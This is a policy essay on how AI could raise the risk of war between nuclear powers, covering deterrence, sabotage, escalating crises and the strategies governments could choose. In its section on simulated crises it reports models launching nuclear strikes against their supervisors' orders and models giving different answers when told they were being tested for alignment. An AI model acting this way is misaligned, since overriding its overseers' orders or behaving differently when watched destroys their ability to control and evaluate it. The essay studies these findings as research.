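An abrupt gain would threaten a nuclear-armed state's survival only if it cancelled that state's ability to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang more carefully distinguish two possibilities. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could project power widely and subdue its rivals while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. With a "strategic monopoly", it would also overturn the nuclear balance and could do as it liked with its rivals.

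*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI might make a disarming first strike possible. Better intelligence analysis could reveal where warheads, missiles and submarines are, and autonomous weapons could disable command posts and nuclear weapons before the other country had time to respond.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why even an imperfect version of this would matter. Suppose that a first strike disarms the enemy with probability *π* and brings a prize *V*. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction *D*, and it pays a cost *I* either way. Striking is worthwhile only if

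*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, an attacker with an even chance of success would need a prize worth more than 1,020, while one with a 99% chance would need a prize worth just over 20. The paper argues that nothing similar would restrain an AGI race, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and the loser would have no second strike. But the model assumes that the winner would have this advantage, which is the point in dispute.

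James Fearon, whose 1995 model explains preventive war, doubts that AGI would create the shift in power that the model requires, at least against a nuclear-armed state. In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that such a shift would require AGI to allow either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and that both are extremely unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% reliable, they would all succeed only 37% of the time. Building in spares might improve the odds, but the attacker would have no way to find out what they were. Even destroying 99% of China's roughly 600 warheads would be a disaster, because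 six would be left. The defender could also add decoys, and Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining the sensor data needed to see through them could be beyond any computer.

A cyberattack on the enemy's command system would avoid some of these problems, but its effects would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons. Fearon expects states to respond by isolating these systems more strictly from outside networks and using codes printed on paper.

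Defence against retaliation looks harder still. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and nuclear bombs don't have to arrive by missile. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross long distances by itself, partly because it worried about American missile defence. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal instead.

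The best reply to Fearon comes from *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which points out that countries generally take a very long time to modify the systems on which strategic defence depends. If AI greatly sped up science, an adversary might find new ways to defeat these systems faster than engineers could fix them. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines that the United States plans to build. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, sensing would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of these submarines was first deployed.

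Fearon's argument partly answers this, because the attacker has to wait for hardware too. Even a brilliant sensor design can't detect submarines until factories have built thousands of the sensors and a navy has learned to use them. In that time, a rival would probably notice and start on countermeasures. Software-only attacks and better analysis of data from existing sensors don't require new hardware, so the danger to deterrence is likely to show up there first. Fearon argues convincingly that no leader could be confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear power, but it is less clear that every nuclear power would stay well prepared during a decade of very fast change. Measures to restore deterrence, such as hiding a bomb in a rival's port, could also be dangerous in themselves, as Fearon accepts.

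Nuclear weapons also don't protect everything a state cares about. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail. North Korea, with a tiny economy, can deter an American invasion because its rulers' survival is at stake. But AI could help a state seize or hold territory that its opponent would not risk a nuclear war over. Taiwan might be such a place. If Beijing or Washington expected AI to shift the local military balance there within a few years, the bargaining model would apply to the island even though neither country's survival was at stake, and "subnuclear dominance" would be enough to cause a war.

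### Whether a mistaken belief would be enough

Governments act on what they expect, so the expectation of a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if such an advantage is impossible. This is the central point of Mueller's essay. *Against racing to AGI* cites earlier RAND work suggesting that the mere impression that an adversary can find one's missiles might undermine deterrence.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs about AI change what officials want to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's "Day After" games who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the US government to bypass its usual procedures. The games were discussions without real consequences, and a more aggressive response need not mean an attack. Still, it is worrying that participants disagreed about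 such a choice partly because they defined AGI differently.

Leaders' beliefs could be just as unsettled. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, described decision makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that such uncertainty might either strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger they can't see clearly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) predicts that rivals will stay uncertain and suggests that American promises of restraint might then keep them from attacking.

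Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make a preventive attack more likely, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared for everything else AI might do. The dilemma is less severe than it looks, because leaders could accept both that AI will be very powerful and Fearon's reasons why it would not disarm a nuclear state. Advisers do the most harm if they tell leaders how powerful AI will be without also explaining those reasons.

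History suggests that expecting a shift in the balance of power is seldom enough to make a state launch a preventive attack. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb, but decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. No state is known to have launched a preventive strike on the nuclear programme of a country that already had the bomb.

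Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think leaders might risk war if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The US government accepted a serious risk of nuclear war over a shift in power, but the president chose a blockade over the air strike that several advisers wanted. Mueller's example of Japan in 1941 is more worrying, because its leaders chose a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

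To launch a preventive attack, a leader has to believe that the rival's AI will soon make nuclear deterrence useless, but that the attacker can survive the rival's nuclear weapons today. The leader also has to believe that the rival will exploit its AI lead ruthlessly, but will respond mildly to an attack on the source of that lead. These beliefs fit together awkwardly, and few leaders are likely to hold all of them about an open missile strike. They are much easier to hold about sabotage that nobody can trace.

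An analyst can turn this into an estimate by taking Burdette and Demelash's four variables in order and estimating how likely each is, given the ones before it. The percentages below are invented and cover one government over ten years.

| Step | Open strike | Deniable sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders believe the rival is about to gain a decisive lead | 20% | 20% |
| They expect the rival to use that lead against them | 50% | 50% |
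| They think an attack is likely enough to work to be worth trying | 20% | 50% |
| They accept the risk of retaliation | 10% | 50% |
| All four | 0.2% | 2.5% |

Anything that makes leaders more likely to believe the first step raises both totals in proportion, so tripling the probability of that belief would triple the probability of both an open strike and sabotage. Dispersing and hardening data centres makes the third step less likely, and it might do more to prevent an open strike than to prevent a cheap cyberattack.

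Sabotage is more than twelve times as likely as an open strike in this example, so an estimate that covered only deliberate war would miss most of the danger. Some sabotage would be discovered, and the victim would have to decide how to respond. If one act of sabotage in ten led to war, sabotage would add 0.25 percentage points to the risk of war, slightly more than the open strike that most of the theory describes.

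## How to trace the ways a crisis could escalate

If sabotage in a data centre or a collision between rival ships leads to war, it does so through the decisions officials make afterwards, usually in a hurry and with poor information. An analyst can take those decisions one at a time and ask whether each would have gone the same way with the AI of 2020, and then whether it would have gone the same way with the US-China relations of 2015. If reversing either change alone would have stopped the crisis at some step, that step depends on both trends together.

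| Step | What AI changes | What rivalry changes |
|---|---|---|
| An incident occurs | More people can cause one, and AI agents can cause one by accident | The two countries' ships, aircraft and hackers operate close together |
| Each government works out what happened | Analysis is faster, but fakes are more convincing | Officials suspect the rival first |
| Officials draw up options | Models can draft assessments and plans in minutes | Concessions look like weakness |
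| Leaders choose | They may have less time | Backing down costs more with allies and at home |
| Armed forces act | They can hit more targets each day | Each side has reason to hit early |
| Nuclear forces become involved | Better sensors and cyberattacks may threaten them | Each side reads the other's alert as preparation to strike |

Most crises stop well before the last row. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island, and the Chinese pilot died. China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days, then released them in return for a carefully worded letter of regret. The two governments had time to negotiate the wording, and nobody was circulating convincing fake recordings of the collision.

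### Why most routes to war look unlikely

Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examined six pathways by which AI could lead to war, including a shift in the balance of power, and thought most of them unlikely. The wider debate supplies its own candidates, and there are reasons to doubt each of them:

- A shift in the military balance could tempt the stronger side to attack. But armies absorb new technology slowly, and AI may help defenders too. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advises American forces to use AI to support mass, deception, decentralised command and cyber resilience, all of which can help a force survive an attack.
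- Fear of a future shift could prompt a preventive attack, though few leaders are likely to hold all the beliefs that an open strike requires.
- Uncrewed weapons could make war look cheap. They would spare some soldiers, but a war between the United States and China would still wreck trade and risk nuclear retaliation.
- Mass unemployment could tempt a leader to look for an enemy abroad. The usual example of such a war is Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982, and the Argentine government did not expect Britain to fight.
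- False information or bad advice could lead officials to misjudge a rival. Governments have several sources of information, however, and can often wait for more.
- Machines could act too fast for people to stop them, or without permission. Governments have strong reasons to keep control of any decision that could start a war.

The last two matter most once a crisis has begun, because they could produce a war that neither government wanted. The others affect how willing each side is to fight when the crisis arrives.

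If leaders hold mistaken beliefs, a crisis can also escalate in ways that the facts would otherwise rule out. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives the example of 1914, when European leaders thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. That belief hurried them into war, but the new technology turned out to favour the defender. Many people now believe that AI rewards whoever strikes first. This will be hard to check, because governments can't count a rival's AI as they once counted its warships. The British and German navies both knew, for example, that Britain launched 29 large warships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany launched 17.

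### A cyberattack that nobody claims

In one hypothetical crisis, the Chinese coast guard has been stopping freighters near Taiwan for two weeks when malicious software shuts down a power station in California. Several hospital patients die, and nobody claims responsibility for the attack.

Chinese military hackers would be the obvious suspects, but AI has added others. A criminal group could have used a model that anyone can download, or a third country might want the two powers to fight. There might even be no attacker in the usual sense, as when OpenAI's agents broke into two companies.

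Investigators find code that resembles the work of a known Chinese unit. How much this should change the president's mind depends on how easily someone else could have imitated it. The rule for updating a belief is

*odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if China did it*

This table gives the resulting probability that China was responsible, using invented numbers.

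| | Code is hard to imitate (8 times likelier) | Code is easy to imitate (2 times likelier) |
|---|---|---|
| Calm relations (10% suspicion beforehand) | 47% | 18% |
| Tense dispute (50% suspicion beforehand) | 89% | 67% |

Suppose the president would retaliate if more than 60% sure that the suspected country was responsible. In calm times, neither kind of evidence would be enough. During the dispute, the rivalry makes either kind enough. But if AI has made the code easy to imitate, the chance of punishing an innocent country rises from 11% to 33%.

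If China was innocent, its leaders would now see an unprovoked American attack, and might conclude that Washington was using the blackout as a pretext. The target of the retaliation would matter a great deal, because a network that carries orders to ordinary missile units may also carry orders to nuclear ones. An intruder trying to disable the ordinary units can look like one preparing to disable the nuclear units. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that new technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, which gives states a reason to strike first. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons could hit nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. It cites an Indian attack on such infrastructure during the 2025 war with Pakistan, though that war did not turn nuclear.

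The California case would probably stop early as well. States have attacked each other's computers for decades without starting a war. The damage is usually repairable, and the victim can respond with sanctions or criminal charges. Waiting also helps, since another week of investigation might strengthen weak evidence, and AI could speed up that work. The danger is greatest if the blackout looks like the start of an invasion, because waiting would then seem reckless.

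### A blockade of Taiwan

The second case begins when Beijing announces that all ships bound for Taiwan must first be inspected at a Chinese port. Most shipping companies stay away. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores only a couple of weeks' supply of natural gas, so its government has little time to respond as chip exports slow and then stop.

The often-quoted claim that Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips comes from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. It put Taiwan's share of world capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres, which include AI processors, at 92% in 2019. Their 2024 report put the share at 69% in 2022 and forecast that it would fall to 47% by 2032 as factories opened in the United States and elsewhere. A straight line between the 2022 and 2032 figures gives roughly 60% for 2026. AI's dependence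 on Taiwan is greater than that share, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading American AI chips. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but in late 2025 the AI chips it made there still had to go to Taiwan for final assembly.

This concentration could make Taiwan a more tempting target if Beijing wanted to cripple American AI. China couldn't expect to take over the industry, because the factories need foreign machines, chemicals and maintenance, and would stop working in a war. It could only deny the chips to everyone, including its own companies, which buy many less advanced ones from Taiwan. That loss gives China a reason not to attack, but American export controls have weakened it somewhat, since China loses less from the destruction of chips it was not allowed to buy.

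Denial would also work slowly, because American companies would keep the chips they already had. If they began with five times China's computing power, roughly the ratio in March 2025, and American capacity then stood still while Chinese factories increased China's by half each year, China would need four years to catch up. A blockade would therefore come too late if Beijing feared that the United States was months from a decisive advantage. If the advantage were many years away, Beijing could address the problem by building chip factories, without risking a war.

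Taiwan's chips give it some protection, because Washington depends on them and so has another reason to intervene, which Beijing must take into account. But that protection weakens as production moves to Arizona, and no chip supply is worth a nuclear war. US dependence on the chips could also make a blockade more dangerous once it had begun. A president who could have negotiated for months over sovereignty might face pressure from AI companies, investors and generals to reopen the strait within weeks.

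On balance, AI probably has little effect on Beijing's willingness to start a conflict over Taiwan. It has a larger effect on what happens once a conflict has begun, because it raises the American stake in Taiwan and adds weapons that might misfire. If AI quickly shifted the local military balance, that could matter more than Taiwan's chips, but it is hard to predict which side would gain. Cheap drones, for example, could sink China's landing craft but could also overwhelm Taiwan's air defences.

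### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested what language models would do in situations like these. In each simulation, copies of a single model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began neutrally, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. Most of the models escalated even from the neutral start, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out. The same paper describes a 2025 experiment on 12 newer models in which some launched nuclear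 strikes against their supervisors' orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent it.

Only one of these experiments compared models directly with experts. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave 214 national security specialists, working in 48 teams, a crisis scenario set near Taiwan in 2026. An American carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats, and the teams had to recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second round, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese crew members. In the final set-up, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games by simulating a team's discussion.

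GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick targets. Telling the simulated players that they were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

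In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that did not have to match the announcement.

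At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two resulted from a rule that made some actions more extreme than the player intended. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

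Deadlines seem to have affected how GPT-5.2 played. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its open-ended games, mostly because it showed restraint, but won six of the eight that had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the change. But the pattern is troubling for a case like the blockade, in which the gas runs out on a known date.

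The rules of Payne's game account for much of the headline result. The side that acts more forcefully gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a side with enough territory wins outright. A player that concedes automatically loses ground. The players also have no personal stake, such as families in the target cities. A game like this can show how models reason about threats, but the 95% figure doesn't measure how often a real crisis would turn nuclear.

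A much larger test gave different results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose an action in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country being advised and the wording, and ran each version five times per model, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. The country affected the answers more than the wording did. On average, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

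The two results differ less than they appear to, because Payne's players had to choose repeatedly. A game lasted 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices in total. If each choice had carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of the games would have included it. The rules of the game and differences between the models could explain the rest of the difference. A model that looks safe in a single answer may therefore not be safe over a long crisis.

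Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks a model once could get different advice by asking the same question again.

Telling a language model that it is being tested can change its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The study collected 12,800 judgements, and half of the prompts included a sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values. That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence,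 while civilian deaths were the strongest influence on 12 with it, mainly because the models gave less weight to success. A defence ministry that tells a model it is being tested may therefore buy one that behaves differently in use.

### From a simulated crisis to a real one

The more relevant danger is that people will follow a language model's advice in a crisis, since no government proposes to let one run the crisis itself. Futurism reports that combatant commanders have asked for a tool that could draw on war-game results for them in a crisis. The Arms Control Association worries that commanders under pressure will pick from a menu of computer-generated options and overlook more creative ones. People also tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias.

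Military training may reduce that bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to it. But an experiment at an academy, like Payne's game, only loosely resembles a real crisis. It also can't show what would happen if senior officers adopted a flawed system and told everyone below them to use it.

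The experiments are therefore most useful for finding faults in a model before anyone relies on it. They show that models can be inconsistent, sensitive to deadlines and reluctant to concede. None of them measures how much a model's help improves or worsens officials' decisions. Researchers could measure this by giving the same crisis scenario to teams with and without a model.

### Warning time and nuclear command

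AI Frontiers estimates that a country has roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and choose a response, and argues that hypersonic glide weapons could cut this to less than ten. These weapons fly no faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but AI-assisted guidance helps them steer around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later. For the United States, less than ten minutes is close to a worst case, because its satellites can detect the heat of the launch even if they cannot tell where the weapon will land. A country with fewer satellites would lose more of its warning time.

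Faster conventional war could also give leaders less time to decide. During the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI to help hit more than 10,000 targets, or about one every four minutes. In a war with China, strikes at that pace could easily hit a radar or headquarters that also served nuclear forces, and the president might learn of it only after Beijing had reacted. Time to reconsider can be vital, as it was in the Cuban missile crisis, when American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them.

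AI Frontiers nevertheless confidently predicts that no government will let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Nobody has data from past nuclear wars to train it on, and an enemy might manipulate the data it receives. Political leaders also rarely doubt their own judgement enough to hand over the most important decision of their lives. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military to suppliers found none for nuclear decisions. Washington and Beijing have also agreed that people should keep control of the launch decision, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus on this.

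Fear of a first strike can make automating nuclear retaliation attractive. The Soviet Union, for example, built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to pass on the order to retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident states are that they could retaliate, the less reason they have to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces. China has a smaller arsenal than the United States, so it has more to fear from AI that could find its missiles. An American programme to track Chinese launchers could therefore push Beijing towards the kind of automation that Washington least wants.

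A ban on AI launch decisions also doesn't cover most of the system. Many people between the sensors and the president filter data, judge whether an attack is real and prepare options, and AI could assist any of them. The Pentagon seems to have no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in these roles, according to Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in Futurism. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Depending on its quality, an AI system might have recognised the sunlight or given Petrov a fluent but false explanation of why the missiles were real.

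AI Frontiers concludes that human choices remain the main danger, which is convincing for the decision to launch nuclear weapons. But as AI does more of the work leading up to that decision, it becomes harder to tell how much of the decision is human. The argument is a good reason to focus less on AI launching weapons by itself and more on false warnings, overconfident leaders and too little time to decide. Those dangers existed before AI, and so did some of the remedies, such as keeping nuclear and conventional networks apart.

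### Whether faster progress would be safer

If uncertainty causes so many of these problems, it might be better to get through the uncertain period quickly, as Sarah Kreps argues in her essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the danger is greatest before AGI, while states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a faster and more transparent path to AGI would shorten the dangerous period. Governments could then use AGI to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out, and rivals whose forecasts agreed would be less likely to misread each other.

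Her argument depends on the assumptions that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can see enough of each other's progress, through test results or the size of data centres, to keep their expectations realistic. She accepts that states will be tempted to hide their progress.

If the uncertain period lasts 20 years and carries a 1% risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18%. Shortening the period to ten years lowers the total to about 10% if the annual risk stays the same, but if hurrying doubles the annual risk, the total is back at about 18%. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects haste to make international crises likely. Kreps's argument for speed works only if that added risk is smaller than the risk avoided by shortening the period.

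Her argument also depends on the world being safer after AGI, because otherwise the danger continues. Her own comparison with nuclear weapons is discouraging. The crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba all came after the United States had the bomb, and the Cuban crisis came 13 years after the first Soviet test, so the arrival of the technology did not end the uncertainty. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* adds a reason for caution about any large change. The annual risk of nuclear war seems fairly low, so cutting it to a tenth would remove little risk, while multiplying it by ten could be catastrophic. For example, a risk of 0.5% a year would become 0.05% or 5%. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average is about 2.5%, five times the present risk.

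The experiments partly test her hope that AI forecasts will converge, and so far the forecasts have not converged. Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models in pairs, and 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different answers about escalation. If Washington and Beijing each consulted their own model, they might become more confident in conflicting predictions. Payne's models often predicted their opponents well but failed badly when a deadline changed how an opponent behaved. More capable systems may do better. The two governments could also agree to run the same model, though each would then wonder whether the other had tampered with it.

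Events since Kreps wrote in September 2025 also weaken the case for hurrying. AI agents now do some of the work of AI research, which makes a wait of 15 to 30 years look long, and if the wait is shorter, hurrying saves less time. Progress has been fast but not very transparent, because the leading companies keep their strongest models private. Even public test results may not reassure a rival, as the American reaction to Kimi K3 showed.

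The more persuasive half of her proposal is transparency. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and watching the energy use of data centres, which governments could do whether AI developed slowly or quickly. Full openness about who is ahead could still intensify a close race, as some of the formal models predict. But a government in a crisis mainly needs to know that its rival is not about to do something drastic, and checks on large, visible facilities could show this without revealing exactly how good the rival's AI is.

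## How to choose a strategy

Inspecting data centres could calm a crisis, but a government also needs a policy for the years between crises. It could race to a lasting lead, threaten to sabotage any rival that tries for one, make itself hard to hurt, promise not to exploit its advantages, or agree with its rival to limit AI. The table compares these strategies on four questions.

| Strategy | What it assumes about AI | Effect on the fear of being overtaken | Effect on care in development | First sign of failure |
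|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing to a lasting lead | A small lead can become decisive, and the leader can control what it builds | Raises it in the country that is behind | Lowers it, unless the leader spends its lead on precautions | The government drops a safeguard to protect its lead |
| Threatening sabotage (MAIM) | Rivals can spot a dangerous project and stop it in time | Lowers it only if sabotage works reliably | Raises it if threats target the riskiest research | Developers hide or bury their data centres |
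| Resilience (Rideout) | Its course is unpredictable, but a prepared country can absorb the shocks | Lowers it in the prepared country | Little direct effect | Tests keep finding the same weak points |
| Mutual restraint | Gains come gradually and unevenly | Lowers it if each side believes the other | Raises it slightly by easing the pressure | One side makes a sudden leap and stops explaining its intentions |
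| An agreed limit | Dangerous work needs facilities that inspectors can find | Lowers it while inspections work | Raises it by removing the reward for haste | Chips go missing, or a government turns inspectors away |

### Racing to a lasting lead

The best-known argument for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months could be decisive. He urged American laboratories to guard their secrets much more closely and predicted that the government would take charge of the final stage. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Washington would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of the technology if China accepted limits on its spread.

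American policy follows only part of this plan. *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, aims to cut regulation, build data centres and export American AI to allies. Industry lobbyists quoted in Lawfare cited the race with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. But the US government has not set up a central project to build AGI, and it has loosened controls on chip sales to China.

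The main advantage of racing is that the US can do it without China's consent. If China would break any agreement, a US lead may be the only way to gain time for precautions.

The most damaging objection to racing relies on the racers' own assumptions. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race would make a great-power war and loss of control more likely and would undermine liberal democracy, according to a summary in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. There is much less to win by racing unless superintelligence would bring dominance, and if it would, rivals have a strong reason to attack whoever is about to build it.

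Lawfare adds that the AI competition has no finish line. A country that reaches AGI first will still have a rival some months behind it. To keep its lead, it must either improve faster indefinitely or stop the rival from catching up, and stopping the rival may require the coercion the rival feared all along. Aschenbrenner's deal is supposed to prevent this, but Washington would offer the deal just as it was about to gain the power to break it.

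### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). They predict that a great power would sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence rather than wait for it to succeed. They propose making this threat more orderly to deter such bids. They also want countries to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to stay economically competitive.

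The sabotage could start with cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Governments would discuss in advance which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would also open their projects to some inspection and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals felt they had to strike early.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a rough probability for each, assuming that the ones before it are true:

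1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The claims also affect each other. If China expected the US to retaliate forcefully, it would be less likely to attempt sabotage, so a firm American threat would lower the probability of the second and third claims. Even if a balance of threats emerged, it might not last, because one side could try to build superintelligence in secret.

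*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the first detailed criticism from RAND, came out in the same month as the proposal. It argued that a state would lose about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. In that case, the state might as well continue. Suppose success is worth 10, sabotage works nine times in ten, and halting is worth 0. If the state loses only the programme when sabotage works, continuing is worth 1 on average. The threat deters only if each failure brings a further loss of more than about 1.1.

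Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a racing state would face such extra burdens, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would risk further escalation. Their better answer is to threaten sabotage only against the most dangerous kind of research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. A state could give up that method and keep the rest of its AI, so it would lose much less by backing down than by being sabotaged.

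It may be hard to tell when a rival has crossed that line. AI agents are taking over research tasks a few at a time, so there may be no obvious date when research becomes fully automated. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague limits can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid. But fully automated research would be harder to detect than a national blackout, because a laboratory can automate its work in secret.

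Rehman and colleagues, quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right. In Root's simplest game, for example, the United States and China sabotage each other without any such doctrine. But a government that adopts sabotage as policy has to prepare for it, perhaps by planting malicious software in its rival's data centres. If Chinese engineers found that software during a blockade of Taiwan, they couldn't tell whether Washington had planted it to stop superintelligence or to start a war.

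Hendrycks and Khoja also make two claims in their reply that are in tension. They say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, and that early, limited sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. But sabotage can do that only if the rival knows who did it and why, and an unexplained failure in a training run might look like a software fault.

Other critics doubt MAIM's premise. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* questions whether a country only months ahead could gain a decisive advantage. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) treats MAIM as an example of the AI industry's hype. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that automated research could quickly turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

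MAIM is more useful as a warning to countries that plan to race than as a doctrine for governments to adopt. Even Delaney's 25% is high enough that an American government planning a crash programme should expect sabotage.

### Making the country hard to hurt

In nuclear planning, a force "rides out" an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering a rival's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy's priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

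In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists ways to make an attack less likely to succeed. A country can intercept attacks, hide or strengthen its facilities, or keep spare capacity, including in allied countries. If sabotage would set American AI back by two weeks rather than two years, Beijing has much less reason to try it. Some of these measures also help against criminals and accidents.

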